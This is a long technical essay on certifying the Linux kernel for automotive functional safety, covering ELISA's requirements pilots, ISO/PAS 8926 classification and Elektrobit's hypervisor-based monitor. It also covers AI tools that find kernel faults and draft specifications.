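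The hash is a crude way to detect changes in a function's behaviour. It changes even when a developer only corrects a spelling mistake. It also does not cover the other functions that the function calls, so a developer may change the function's behaviour by altering one of those without changing the hash.

### What the tracing pilot found

The first pilot covered part of the tracing subsystem, which records what the kernel does while it runs. According to ELISA's *Linux Kernel Requirements* (2025), the group agreed on this choice with Steven Rostedt, the subsystem's maintainer. Paoloni then worked out the intended behaviour of functions in one file, `trace_events.c`.

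*Crossing the Semantic Gap*, a December 2025 talk by Wolber, Paoloni and Stewart, reports that the work covered about 10 percent of the file and took 34 emails in eight threads. At that rate the whole file would take about 340 emails, though some of the early emails surely went into settling the method.

The work uncovered a bug. When the kernel failed to switch off a tracing event, one function discarded the error instead of returning it to its caller. Rostedt accepted the fix. The analysis also revealed a redundant flag, which kernel developers later removed.

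Another finding was that a program reading an event's status could get the wrong one if it asked for too few characters. Paoloni proposed rejecting such requests. Rostedt declined because nobody had reported a problem, but he was happy to have the current behaviour documented. The group concluded that it is easy to mistake a feature for a bug, and began to write assumptions of use into the descriptions.

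In April 2025 Rostedt compared two descriptions of the same function. The first went through the code step by step, flag by flag. Rostedt thought it looked like pseudocode and doubted its usefulness. The second described what the function should achieve for each combination of inputs. Wolber and colleagues paraphrase Rostedt as calling it great and saying it would save relearning complicated code before every change. Both descriptions mention the redundant flag, so both went out of date when the flag was removed a few months later.

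### One requirement and its test

The second pilot covered `/dev/mem`, the file through which a privileged program can read and write physical memory. Pierce had already noted in 2002 that such a file weakened the separation between programs. In *some /dev/mem specifications and traced testing* (Paoloni, 2026), the third version of the proposal, four numbered behaviours describe the function `read_mem`:

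1. It checks whether the requested address range is valid.
2. It checks for each page, a fixed-size block of memory, whether the program may read it.
3. It copies the data, but supplies zeros for restricted or unmapped pages.
4. It moves the file position forward by the number of bytes copied.

Alessandro Carminati of Red Hat wrote the tests with KUnit, the kernel's unit testing framework. One test requests 64 bytes from an address outside the valid range and checks that the function returns the error code EFAULT and leaves the file position unchanged. The test's header cites read_mem.1 and read_mem.4, so a developer can see which behaviours to look at if it fails. The header also lists a third expectation, that the function writes nothing into the program's buffer, but the test does not check this, so a faulty version that leaked data before returning the error would pass.

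In another test, the requirement and the code differ. The test tries to read 64 bytes across the border between a readable page and a forbidden one. The function copies 32 bytes, reaches the forbidden page and returns the error EPERM. According to behaviour 4 and the comment above the test, the file position should have moved by 32 bytes. But the test checks that the position has not moved, which matches the kernel code, where the error is returned before the position is updated.

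Either the requirement is incomplete or the function has a minor bug. The submitted test cites behaviour 4 in its header, but it passes and so does not reveal the mismatch. A test written strictly from behaviour 4 would have failed, and someone would have had to decide which to correct.

### Why the maintainers refused

Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, had responded to the second version in September 2025. In that version, Paoloni used formal "shall" sentences for */dev/mem*. Corbet's first reaction was that they repeated the code in a different language. He asked why developers who were not convinced that the code was correct should trust the specification more. Paoloni answered that a mismatch between the two forces people to examine both.

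Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2025) was blunter, calling the effort "folly" in *Add testable code specifications*. He asked which functions needed such descriptions, who would write them and who would maintain them for the next 40 years. When certification bodies had wanted such documents, vendors had supplied them as a thick book outside the kernel. In every case he knew of, the book went out of date while the users updated Linux anyway. He also pointed out that the tests submitted with the formal specifications did not follow the kernel's own documented rules for tests.

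Wolber (2025) replied in the same thread that regulators required no such functions: "This is not for regulators." The purpose was to spare maintainers from explaining the same code repeatedly. Offering this benefit may be the best way to interest maintainers, who have no duty to help carmakers, but it also weakens the promise to carmakers. In the December talk, Wolber and colleagues described the descriptions as voluntary, written after the code, and initially neither complete nor necessarily correct. An assessor of a finished product needs a complete set of descriptions for everything the safety argument relies on.

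The third version, in February 2026, dropped the "shall" wording and followed the existing comment format more closely. Greg Kroah-Hartman now objected to the numbers that link behaviours to tests, predicting that they would become inconsistent without an automatic check. Developers had failed for more than 20 years to keep much simpler lists consistent, even within one file.

The patch supports this objection. The description of the function `memory_lseek` is headed "memory_leeek behavior", and the one for `open_port` lists "expectations" where the others list "behavior". Under the proposed scheme, both inconsistencies break the link to any test that uses the expected name. Paoloni (2026), in *Documentation*, offered to add checks for duplicate and missing identifiers when developers build the documentation and tests, or to drop the identifiers.

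The maintainers rejected this version too. By June 2026 Paoloni and colleagues had decided to keep the requirements and test specifications in a separate repository and invite interested maintainers to review them. This approach does not require everyone's agreement, but it is close to the book that Greg Kroah-Hartman described. Fingerprints would identify outdated entries, but the group would still need people to update them after every kernel release.

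### From requirement to evidence

ELISA has tools for most steps in tracing a requirement to its evidence. One such requirement might be that the kernel wakes the lamp checker no more than 10 milliseconds late.

**SPDX** is an open standard format for listing the parts of a software product. Version 3.1, still a draft in June 2026, adds a functional safety profile with records for requirements and their verification. One record would hold the 10-millisecond requirement, its identifier and the reason for it. Another would describe how to verify it, by a method such as test, review or analysis, and the conditions that must hold beforehand, such as a given processor load. Further records would link the test program and its log, and give a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. Assumptions of use have their own record type. Because the format is machine-readable, a carmaker could in principle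 combine Linux records with those for its own software.

BASIL, an ELISA tool, manages the links between these items. In the February exchange, Paoloni suggested using BASIL or StrictDoc to draw a graph linking tests to behaviours. A maintainer could use the graph to look up the tests affected by a change to the timer requirement, or to find requirements that have no test. BASIL cannot determine whether a linked test checks its requirement, so the `read_mem` test with the unmoved file position would appear as a valid link.

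KernelCI is a public service that builds new kernel versions and tests them on hardware in several laboratories. During the August 2025 discussion of */dev/mem*, Paoloni suggested working out with the KernelCI developers how to define tests and trace them to specifications. For the lamp, KernelCI could run the timer test on every new version, so a regression might surface before a carmaker chose that version. The carmaker would still have to repeat the test on its own board and configuration.

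stress-ng tests a system under heavy load, with several hundred routines that overload the processor, memory, storage or network drivers. Goodtech's *Linux dans les systèmes critiques* reports that ELISA took in stress-ng and Cregit in October 2026. A timer that meets its limit on an idle computer may miss it when other programs fill the memory. But an artificial load is not necessarily the worst load that a car will produce.

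Cregit finds the change that introduced each token in the source code, meaning each individual name, number or operator. Git works line by line, so a developer who only renames a variable becomes the last author of the whole line. An engineer could use Cregit to find who chose the comparison that decides whether a timer has expired. The commit message could then help to recover the original intent, if the author wrote it down. *Approaches on Assessing Safe Usage of Linux* (Stewart, 2026) lists a 2019 journal article on the tool.

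Requirements are the weakest part of this work. Most of these tools can process thousands of requirements, but the tracing pilot covered only a tenth of one file.

### How much code the tests would have to reach

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests run. At ASIL B, ISO 26262 highly recommends statement coverage (every statement is run) and branch coverage. At ASIL D it also highly recommends MC/DC, for which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. If a function acts only when three conditions are all true, two tests can achieve branch coverage, but MC/DC needs at least four.

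Measuring coverage is relatively easy because the kernel can be built with tools that count executed lines. In a discussion below the blog post, Jones guessed that even "typing monkeys" could reach 95 percent coverage, but that going further would be very difficult. Some of the remaining code is dead, some runs only under conditions that are very hard to reproduce, and some looks reachable, but nobody knows how to make it run.

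Mc Guire's minimal configuration for a PC had about 600,000 lines. If tests reached 95 percent of them, engineers would have to explain or test the remaining 30,000 one by one. Many of these lines would handle errors, such as memory running out between two particular steps, and a tester would have to provoke each error. The next kernel release would change some of the lines.

Writing the tests also takes a lot of work. The function `read_mem` has 86 lines and Carminati's test file has 1,323, about 15 lines of test for each line of code. At that ratio, the minimal configuration would need more than 9 million lines of tests. A larger project would need fewer because it would share helper code, and existing tests already cover part of the kernel. But even a tenth of that figure would exceed the size of the code under test.

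ELISA's requirements initiative concentrates on documenting expectations and tracing them to developers' intent. It leaves tests with measured coverage to possible later projects. This order is reasonable because coverage without requirements shows only that a line of code ran, not that it behaved correctly.

### Faults that AI tools find

According to Wolber and colleagues, the kernel received 13,610 commits marked as fixes in 2021 and 13,618 in 2025, with little variation between. This steady number might have suggested a stable process, as the stable updates did to Mc Guire. The surge of 2026 followed, which Torvalds attributes mostly to AI tools. Commit counts include other changes, so they do not show how many faults the tools found.

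The surge still shows how much the older estimates of remaining faults depended on how hard people looked. If a kernel has 1,000 faults and its users find 1 percent of the remaining ones each month, developers will fix 10 in the first month. If a new tool raises the rate to 5 percent, they will fix 50. The kernel then improves faster, with 540 of the old faults left after a year instead of 886, although the number of fixes alone could suggest that it had become five times worse.

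The surge is good evidence that the earlier, steady rate reflected limited searching. It is not evidence that Linux has become less safe. A company whose safety case relied on a low or falling number of fixes would have to revise that case.

These tools might allow a better estimate of how many faults remain. An engineer could run one on an old kernel whose later fixes are known and measure what share of the known faults it finds. If it found 80 percent of them and then 8 new faults in the current version, about 2 similar faults might remain. This works only if the model did not learn the fixes in training and if the unknown faults resemble the known ones.

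AI models can also write the missing specifications. *Kernel API Specification Framework* (Levin, 2026) uses language models to write all its specifications of kernel interfaces. Kernel developer Sasha Levin had proposed such a framework almost ten years earlier but found it impractical to write the descriptions. The third version, from April, covered the open, close, read and write system calls. With a debugging option switched on, the kernel checks the parameters and results of these calls against their specifications at run time.

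Corbet found this "interesting stuff" but worried that people would not take the time to create and maintain the entries. Levin (2026), in *kernel/api*, expected models to write most of them and humans to correct the drafts. Kicinski (2026), replying to the proposal, questioned the demand. The networking developers had offered machine-readable descriptions of one interface to the people behind syzbot, an automatic testing service, but they showed little interest.

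### When a requirement repeats a mistake

Levin's approach could remove the shortage of authors, which was one of Greg KH's main objections. But it makes Corbet's objection more pressing, because a model that reads a faulty function can fluently describe the fault as intended behaviour, and a test based on that description will pass. Levin also compares specifications at different levels. If a system call is specified as allocating no memory but calls a function specified as allocating it, one specification must be wrong. This reveals contradictions, but not mistakes that both specifications share.

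Aviation has longer experience with deriving requirements from existing code. Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels (2016) studied the practice for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems*. They warn that such requirements can conceal faults, and want subject experts to judge whether the code's actual behaviour is safe for its purpose. They also reject requirements that resemble pseudocode, because someone can write these without understanding the code. Wolber and colleagues quote this last passage.

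The study also shows that a regulator can accept the method. Verocel derived the missing documents for an open-source library that supports Ada programs, and the FAA approved the library for use at the strictest software level on the Boeing 787. Romanski and Daniels worked for Verocel. The study tested its recommendations on projects that had already won approval, so its results do not show how many mistakes the method misses. The Ada library also changed more slowly than the Linux kernel, which gains thousands of changes every few weeks.

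The kernel pilots support both sides. Paoloni found the discarded error by asking what a function was for, and merely translating the code would not have revealed that error. For the wrong event status, however, the maintainer chose to document the flaw. The resulting requirement repeats the code's behaviour but states it openly, so an integrator can avoid the dangerous use. The `read_mem` test is the bad case because it follows the code where the written requirement differs.

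Wolber replied to Corbet that the original developer should confirm the intent where possible. Failing that, Wolber argued, even a wrong specification helps, because developers can bring code, specification and test into agreement over time. This is plausible for a flaw that someone eventually notices, but it gives less protection to a carmaker that ships a product before then. The original developer may also have left, or may have forgotten the reasons for the code.

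A carmaker can also determine what the kernel should do from the requirements derived from the safety goal, which do not depend on the kernel code. Suppose a kernel function treats a timeout of zero as a command to switch the watchdog off. A requirement derived from the code would describe this behaviour, and its test would pass. But according to the brake lamp analysis, no program may be able to switch the watchdog off while the car is moving. Comparing the two requirements exposes the danger, whether or not the kernel developers consider the behaviour a bug. The requirement derived from the code makes this comparison possible, but it cannot replace the one derived from the safety goal.

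## ISO/PAS 8926 and the classification of existing software, 2024

Requirements derived from the safety goal specify what the kernel must do for the brake warning lamp. The carmaker must also show that Linux meets them, using a method accepted under ISO 26262. Until 2024 the standard offered clause 12, which suits small components, and the proven-in-use clause, which suits software that hardly changes. In January 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8926, a 19-page document that adds a method for larger existing software.

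A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is a type of document that an ISO committee can publish faster than a full international standard because it needs fewer rounds of voting. ISO circulated the final draft of ISO/PAS 8926 in September 2023 for an eight-week vote. A PAS is valid for three years, and ISO can extend it once for another three. After that, the committee must turn it into another type of document or withdraw it. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 does not mention ISO/PAS 8926. A company that uses the PAS relies on the standard's general rule on tailoring, which lets a project change or omit some prescribed activities if it gives good reasons.

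Red Hat, which sells Linux and was developing a version for cars, took part in the work. An article ELISA published in February 2022 describes the company as a member of the effort and criticises ISO 26262 for not supporting complex existing systems. According to ELISA's *ISO-PAS 8926 Overview and ISO 26262 3rd ed. Activity Planning* (2023), experts from several organisations worked on the text for two years. Two Red Hat employees, Roberto Paccapeli and Gabriele Paoloni, presented the result to ELISA. The specification names only the ISO committee behind it, so it is unclear how much of the text came from Red Hat.

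The specification's aim became more modest during development. Early on, it was described as a "detailed and exhaustive qualification concept" for complex software in general, intended to give assurance equivalent to the principles of ISO 26262. ISO's catalogue entry for the 2023 draft still carried that description. The published text provides a framework for integrating existing software into a particular design. Like ELISA, it starts from the system, whereas SIL2LinuxMP had tried to show equivalence for a whole platform.

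### What the integrator needs at the start

ISO/PAS 8926 covers pre-existing software architectural elements (PSAEs). A PSAE is available software, commercial or custom, that was neither built for the project nor developed to conform with ISO 26262. It is safety-related if it has its own safety requirements or if its errors can violate a safety requirement. The specification's first example is an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with each other.

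The integrator must already have a *target software architectural design*, which is the design of the software that will include the PSAE. The integrator develops it under ISO 26262 in the normal way, with software safety requirements and a safety analysis. A company that sells Linux without knowing the vehicle would have to assume such a design, as it would for any Safety Element out of Context.

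ISO/PAS 8926 lists the requirements, design specification and test reports of a pre-existing software architectural element (PSAE) as information that the integrator "can" consider. The integrator can therefore begin without them, although their absence affects the rating and adds work later. Route 3S of IEC 61508 requires documents of this kind.

### Provenance, complexity and the table

The integrator rates the software on two scales. The specification defines provenance as information about the origins, custody and ownership of software. By that definition Linux would do very well, because Git records who wrote each line and who accepted it. The three levels, however, rate the development process:

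- **P1:** There is evidence that the process is based on an appropriate national or international standard. This can be another safety standard, such as IEC 61508, or a general one for software development, such as ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207.
- **P2:** The integrator cannot fully claim P1 but judges the gaps in the process acceptable. Either the risk of systematic faults from these gaps is sufficiently low in the target design, or the integrator can manage it by mitigating the gaps.
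- **P3:** All other cases.

Complexity is how difficult the software is to understand and verify. The integrator chooses measures of complexity, justifies them and applies them. The measures can be quantitative, such as lines of code, or qualitative.

- **C1:** None of the chosen measures indicates high complexity.
- **C2:** The measures indicate high complexity, but the integrator judges it acceptable. Either the resulting risk of systematic faults is sufficiently low in the target design, or it is high but manageable.
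- **C3:** All other cases.

The two ratings together determine the class.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C1** | Class I | Class I (exception 4.4.2.8) | Class II |
| **C2** | Class II (exception 4.4.2.9) | Class II | Class II |
| **C3** | Class II | Class II | Not recommended |

Three clauses modify this result:

- **4.4.2.8** moves software rated P2 and C1 into Class II if dealing with the process gaps requires additional planned safety activities.
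- **4.4.2.9** allows Class I for software rated P1 and C2. The evidence must show that the developers conformed to recognised standards, which has to suggest that the risk from complexity is sufficiently low in the target design.
- **4.4.2.10** excludes Class I if the software has requirements with different ASILs and the integrator does not assign the highest of them to all of it. In Class II, the integrator may be able to use ASIL decomposition within the software.

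ASIL decomposition means meeting one requirement with two independent elements, each with a lower or equal ASIL. For example, an ASIL B requirement can be split into an ASIL B requirement on a monitor and a QM requirement on the rest. ELISA's design for a small watchdog monitor inside the kernel divides the work this way, but the two parts share memory, which makes it hard to call them independent.

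The table does not include the ASIL. Software for a warning lamp and software for steering can therefore end up in the same class, and any difference in treatment has to come from the safety plan. The table also puts software with C3 complexity in Class II if its provenance is P1 or P2, so the specification offers a way to use software even when the integrator could not call the risk from its complexity low or manageable. This fits poorly with one of the specification's notes, which lets an organisation set its own upper limit beyond which software is "excessively unmanageable" and so not recommended. Such a limit could be stricter than the table.

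### The impact analysis

Whatever the software's class, the integrator must carry out an impact analysis, which examines what the software will do in the target design. For an instrument cluster, the analysis might cover Linux's role in running the program that checks the brake lamp.

| Subject of the analysis | In the cluster |
|---|---|
| ASIL of the requirements | ASIL B, from the safety goal for the lamp |
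| External interfaces | System calls for the timer and the watchdog, access to the picture buffers |
| Target environment | The cluster's processor and memory, and the other programs |
| Scheduling, timing and concurrency | Whether the checking program wakes on time, and whether two programs can use a buffer at once |
| Calibration and configuration data | Kernel options and the watchdog timeout |

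The integrator then allocates software safety requirements to the kernel's functions and properties and evaluates whether the kernel meets them. For example, the kernel might have to wake the checking program no more than 10 milliseconds late and keep other software from altering the reference picture of the lamp. The integrator also checks whether the existing documents provide enough evidence. If the kernel does not meet a requirement, the safety plan must define what to do about it.

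#### Functions that the product does not use

An operating system has many functions that a given product doesn't need, and the integrator must show that they cannot interfere with safety. The simplest way is to leave them out of the build, which Linux's configuration options allow for much of the code.

If the integrator cannot deselect a function, the specification suggests verifying freedom from interference by call flow analysis or simulation. Call flow analysis traces which functions can call which others. It can show, for example, that the lamp checker never calls the code for removable disks, directly or indirectly. The Linux kernel makes many calls through tables of addresses that it fills in while running, so a tool that reads only the code can miss real calls or report impossible ones. Call flow analysis also misses stray writes to memory, which can do damage without a call.

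### What each class requires

The integrator qualifies Class I software under clause 12 of ISO 26262, part 8. A small checksum library whose developers followed IEC 61508 would be a typical candidate.

Class II software needs its own plan. If the design information is not enough to evaluate how the software will affect the target design, the integrator must analyse the software's architecture retrospectively and identify its parts. The integrator then evaluates whether the software is suitable and verifies its use. The aims are to control the failure modes that matter in the target design, add safety measures where necessary, and find the software's limitations. For the lamp, the integrator might find that the kernel may alter the reference picture, add a checksum, and test that the cluster detects a corrupted picture.

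The retrospective analysis is likely to be a large part of the work for Linux. ELISA's Safety Architecture group attempted something similar and found a dense network of calls with no documented hierarchy. The specification requires the integrator to document only enough of the kernel to evaluate its use in the target design. But the whole kernel shares memory, so it is difficult to say how much documentation is enough.

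The specification lists work products for all classes and additional ones for Class II. The impact analysis report is listed for all classes, and the integrator can use it to record why the software's complexity is acceptable. The evidence goes into the safety case, which the integrator must keep up to date.

### Classifying the Linux kernel

Linux cannot reach Class I on any reasonable choice of measures, because its size alone indicates high complexity. However, a team could report C1 if it used only average cyclomatic complexity, one of the measures the specification mentions. For a simple function, cyclomatic complexity is the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one, and engineers often treat 10 as the limit. A kernel build with 20,000 functions and an average of 5 would be under that limit, but it would contain about 80,000 decisions, and the average doesn't measure how the functions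 affect each other.

ISO's final draft linked the choice of measures to a clause on software architecture design in part 6 of ISO 26262. That clause calls for properties such as small interfaces and loose coupling between components, which would have drawn attention to the kernel's shared memory. The published text dropped the link. The integrator must still give a rationale for the measures, and an assessor should reject one that leaves out size and coupling.

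That leaves C2 or C3. A team could argue for C2 by pointing out that the build excludes most of the source, that an external watchdog detects hangs and delays, and that a checksum protects the reference picture. An opponent could answer that nobody has listed all the ways one part of the kernel can disturb another, so the team does not know what it has to manage. ELISA (2026) lists memory management, caches, interrupts and scheduling among the Linux features that safety experts often consider unsafe.

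Linux cannot be rated P1 for provenance because the kernel developers did not base their process on any such standard. Version 6.13 alone had 2,001 contributors from 210 organisations, according to Stewart, and they follow no common standard. The rating must therefore be P2 or P3, which reopens the argument of SIL2LinuxMP. To deal with the gaps, a team could write the missing requirement for the timer, test the timer on its own board and re-examine any patches that had little review. A company that maintains its own version of Linux could add its own testing as evidence.

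ELISA's *Update on Planned Processes for Safety Analysis and Documentation of Results* (2023) rejects proven-in-use arguments for Linux, but suggests that historical data might support claims about the stability of core features and about continuous improvement. Such data could slightly strengthen the case for P2, more so for the scheduler than for a new display driver with few users.

The table then gives these results for Linux:

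| Process gaps | Complexity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable (P2) | Acceptable (C2) | Class II |
| Acceptable (P2) | Not acceptable (C3) | Class II |
| Not acceptable (P3) | Acceptable (C2) | Class II |
| Not acceptable (P3) | Not acceptable (C3) | Not recommended |

Linux is "not recommended" only if the integrator decides against it on both development process and complexity. A team can still reach Class II by either arguing that the kernel's complexity is manageable or defending its development process. A note in the specification suggests starting with a conservative judgement when the ratings are unclear. For Linux this would mean starting at P3 and C3, so the team would need evidence to improve at least one rating.

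How ISO/PAS 8926 applies to the kernel also depends on the product. If a separate chip checks the lamp, the kernel might have no safety requirements, and the specification would not apply. The same kernel needs a full analysis if that check runs on Linux.

#### Keeping the classification current

The requirements apply to a specific version and configuration of the software. By Stewart's figures, developers made about 13,000 changes to Linux during the 63 days of work on version 6.13, or 8.6 an hour. A carmaker that moved to a new version would have to reconsider the ratings and much of the evidence behind them.

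Security updates to a version already in use are easier. Stewart proposes checking each fix against a machine-readable list of the source files in the product. If the build does not include the changed code, or the configuration makes it unreachable, the integrator only needs to record this. Otherwise the integrator carries out an impact analysis. Around 11 of the 122 fixes in an average update would need this analysis, based on Mc Guire's figures for version 4.4 and a minimal configuration.

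### Who judges and who checks

The company that integrates the software makes both judgements, chooses the complexity measures and any upper limit, and writes the rationale. For a commercial Linux product, the supplier may do this for an assumed design, and the carmaker must check that the assumptions fit the car.

ISO 26262 provides for checks called confirmation measures, which are reviews, audits and assessments. The standard does not require an outside certification body. How independent the reviewer must be depends on the ASIL. At ASIL B, someone other than the author must review the safety plan and the safety case, but the reviewer can be on the same team. The overall functional safety assessment is only recommended at that level. At ASIL D, the assessor must be independent of the department responsible for the product, including its management and release authority.

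ISO/PAS 8926 makes the evidence in the safety case subject to these measures. For the two ratings, it only notes that determining them "can" be subject to the measures. For the warning lamp, a team could therefore meet the minimum by rating its own kernel P2 and C2 and having a colleague review the documents.

Suppliers that want to convince carmakers usually go further and hire an outside assessor. This improves the check, but the assessor can also be someone who helped develop the supplier's method. Red Hat reports that it developed its approach to complex open-source software with exida, which also assesses the product. Such an assessor knows the method well but is less likely to question its basic assumptions.

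### An honest framework or a licence to proceed

Carmakers were already putting Linux into cars before the specification existed, but a company that wanted to give it a safety function had to stretch clause 12 or invent its own argument. The case for the specification is that the company must now state which process gaps it accepts, which measures of complexity it used and why the remaining risk is tolerable, and an assessor can challenge each statement. Under the specification, the same software may also be acceptable in one design and unacceptable in another.

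The lamp's ASIL also rests on ratings that reasonable teams dispute, so relying on judgement is not a defect in itself. But carmakers have compared ASIL ratings for years and have published examples to calibrate against. "Sufficiently low" and "manageable" have no numerical thresholds, and there is much less experience of applying them to a kernel.

Sceptics can point out that a company normally chooses its operating system years before the car is finished. By the time a safety team classifies the kernel, a rating of "not recommended" would mean replacing the platform. Under this pressure, the team can easily write a rationale for P2 or C2, since it needs only one of the two and chooses the measures itself.

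The ratings are also partly circular. The class determines what further work the team must plan, but the team can assign both P2 and C2 because it expects that work to succeed. For example, a team may rate the kernel's complexity as manageable because it intends to build a monitor. If the monitor later turns out to miss an important kind of memory corruption, the original rating was wrong. A careful team would repeat the classification after verification, and a careful assessor would require it to.

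On balance the specification is a reasonable framework, but the class it produces carries little information. "Class II" means that the software needs further analysis and verification, not that anyone has found it safe. Protection against a convenient rating depends on how good that later work is and how independent its reviewers are. The framework would be more convincing with a published comparison of how separate teams classified the same kernel, and with examples of companies that changed their design after reaching "not recommended".

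### The third edition of ISO 26262

ISO is now revising the whole standard. The project for part 6, on software, began on 21 October 2024, according to the German standards institute's entry for the draft. The comment period for ISO's second working draft of part 8 closed on 3 March 2026. Part 8 contains the clauses on component qualification and proven in use, so it is an obvious place for the rules on existing software.

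On 14 October 2026 ISO opened a 12-week vote on the draft international standard for part 8 and sent its members the guideline in part 10. The vote should end in early January 2027. A draft international standard needs the approval of at least 75 percent of the national bodies that vote, and a final draft must then pass a confirmation vote by the same criteria (ISO, 2026). UL's *what to expect with version 3 of iso 26262* forecast in January 2024 that the third edition would not appear until 2027, which still looks realistic.

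It is not settled whether the new edition of ISO 26262 will absorb ISO/PAS 8926. In June 2026, ELISA described the specification as a bridge for complex software that "migrates into ISO 26262". The official scope of the draft part 8 still lists the qualification of software components and the proven-in-use argument, but has no separate entry for complex existing software. The committee may have put the classification into the clause on component qualification or into part 6, or it may leave it in a separate document. If it stays separate, the specification will reach its six-year limit in January 2030.

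The second edition remains in force, and ISO confirmed its software part in 2024. The draft third edition exempts systems already under development when it is published. A carmaker that starts work on a Linux-based cluster before then could therefore finish it under the 2018 rules and justify using the kernel under ISO/PAS 8926.

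## Elektrobit's monitor outside the Linux kernel, 2024

Elektrobit's product, EB corbos Linux for Safety Applications, avoids the question of how to classify the Linux kernel by placing no safety requirements on it. A safety program runs on Linux, and a monitor outside the kernel blocks any kernel action that would damage the program. Elektrobit developed the product with emlix, a German company that builds embedded Linux systems. According to emlix's *Linux for Safe Applications*, the development took more than six years.

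In *Making it possible to build safe and secure systems with Linux* (2025), Arrighetti and Armbruster, two of the designers, write that they believe Linux is dependable but cannot demonstrate it, and are "not that keen on trying". They regard writing the missing specifications afterwards as reverse engineering, which someone would have to repeat for every release. Neukirchner, a senior director at Elektrobit, goes further in Electronic Design's *Bridging the Gap Between Open-Source Software and Automotive Safety Standards* (2025), criticising initiatives to rewrite safety standards so that companies can argue for Linux. ISO/PAS 8926 is an obvious target, though Neukirchner does not name it.

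### The parts that carry the safety claim

Arm processors run software at different exception levels, and higher levels have more privileges. Ordinary programs run at level 0, the Linux kernel at level 1 and the hypervisor at level 2. Software can access only resources at its own level or below, so a faulty kernel can't change the hypervisor's memory or settings. The hypervisor hosts the monitor, which emlix developed and Elektrobit calls the supervisor.

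| Part | Where it runs | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | Level 2 | ASIL B |
| Monitor | Outside Linux, hosted by the hypervisor | ASIL B |
| Linux kernel under the safety program | Level 1 | QM |
| Safety program and its libraries | Level 0 | ASIL B |
| Ordinary Linux or Android | A separate virtual machine | QM |

The design is unusual because it runs an ASIL B program on a QM kernel. Fraunhofer IKS's *A Linux based OS solution for safety related applications* (2024) confirms that the program and its libraries must comply with the safety standards, as must the hypervisor and the monitor. This limits how much existing Linux software a carmaker can reuse. If the program that checks the brake warning lamp uses an image-processing library, that library needs ASIL B evidence too.

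In *A discussion on misconceptions with Linux and functional safety*, Armbruster describes several ways a carmaker can arrange the parts. The simplest has one virtual machine that runs only safety programs. A second virtual machine can hold the navigation and entertainment software, so its libraries need no safety evidence. The design also supports running both kinds of program on the same kernel, for systems where they must exchange data quickly.

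### Two sets of memory tables

When a program uses a memory address, the processor translates it in two stages. It first uses tables managed by Linux to convert the address into one that Linux treats as physical. It then uses tables managed by the hypervisor to convert that into the real physical address and to check whether the software may read, write or execute there.

The hypervisor keeps two versions of its tables. One gives the safety program full access to its own memory while the program is running, and the other makes that memory read-only while the kernel is running. ELISA found no obvious remedy inside the kernel for stray writes to such memory through the kernel's own map of physical memory, but these writes now fail at the second stage of address translation.

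The kernel sometimes has to write to the program's memory. For example, if the lamp checker requests a network message, the kernel must copy the message into the checker's buffer. The hypervisor intercepts the write and calls the monitor. If the write is legitimate, the hypervisor and the monitor carry it out themselves. Otherwise, the monitor blocks it.

This interception takes processor time. *Hypervisors are scary, So why use them for enabling Linux for Safety* (Javaid, 2025) answers the complaint that hypervisors are slow by citing hardware support in modern chips, but gives no measurements.

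Safety programs must not use system calls that would let the kernel work on their memory without supervision, according to *EB corbos Linux for Safety Applications (EBcLfSA)*, a page from the open-source car software project Eclipse S-CORE. Elektrobit's *EB corbos Linux for Safety Applications Demo Application* gives `ioctl` as an example, although the list of permitted calls is not final. On a production system, a forbidden call triggers the safe state. Linux programs use `ioctl` to control many kinds of devices, including the watchdog in ELISA's example, so a carmaker may have to rewrite parts of an existing program.

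The monitor also checks that the program loads correctly. Each time Linux resumes the program after running something else, the monitor checks the processor's registers, because a wrong value could make the lamp checker compare the wrong pictures. The hypervisor separately checks that the program is running at all, using a health signal that the program must send at regular intervals.

### A faulty driver, step by step

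Suppose the lamp checker keeps a reference picture of the brake warning lamp in its memory, and a sound driver in the same Linux kernel has a wrong pointer.

1. The driver tries to write to the memory that holds the reference picture. Linux's own tables allow this.
2. The processor consults the hypervisor's tables, finds that the memory is read-only for the kernel, and raises an exception instead of completing the write.
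3. The hypervisor calls the monitor. The lamp checker has not asked the kernel for any data there, so the monitor blocks the write.
4. The monitor reports the violation. In the demonstration system that Schlosser, in *Enhancing automotive HPC safety with Linux*, describes, it does so through an output pin connected to an outside computer.
5. Hardware or software chosen by the carmaker brings the cluster to its safe state, for example by blanking the screen.

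Detection is immediate here, and the reference picture is never wrong, but the reaction can take longer. ISO 26262 requires detection and reaction together to fit within the fault tolerant time interval, the shortest time in which a fault could lead to a hazardous event if no safety mechanism intervened. This interval depends on the function, so the carmaker has to set it. For example, if the driver can safely go without a working brake lamp for one second, the screen must be blank within that second.

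Elektrobit also leaves the choice of safe state to the carmaker. Since the blocked write did not harm the lamp checker, a carmaker might prefer to record the event and restart the computer after the trip. That would be risky, because a device driver with a wrong pointer may also have damaged the kernel's own memory.

The monitor does not prevent damage of that kind. If a write through the same pointer reaches the scheduler's list of tasks, it succeeds because the kernel may change its own memory. The lamp checker might then stop running, and the hypervisor would detect this only when the health signal did not arrive. If the program should send a signal every 100 milliseconds and the hypervisor allows one missing signal, it can take up to about 200 milliseconds to detect the failure. In Elektrobit's demo, the hypervisor then enters the safe state, and only a reboot restores the health signal.

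The check on the health signal starts only after the system has had time to boot. In the emulator version of the demo, the delay is about 50 seconds, which is generous because emulators vary in speed. A carmaker needs a much shorter delay or some other protection while the car starts.

Devices can also write to memory without going through the processor. If the sound driver gives the sound chip a wrong address, the chip's write bypasses both sets of tables. Many automotive chips have a separate unit that restricts such writes, and the carmaker has to make sure the hypervisor controls it.

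### Faults that trip no check

Arrighetti and Armbruster do not claim that the kernel works as it should or supplies correct data. A kernel fault can make the lamp checker's result wrong even if the checker's memory remains intact.

| Kernel fault | Response of the monitor or hypervisor | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| The network code delivers an old message saying that the brakes work | None, because the write into the buffer is legitimate | A counter in each message |
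| The kernel's clock runs 20 percent slow | None, unless the health signal becomes late enough | A timer outside Linux |
| The graphics driver supplies an old picture that still shows the lamp | None | A changing mark in each picture |
| The kernel reports that it has sent a command to blank the screen, but has discarded it | None | Confirmation from the display |

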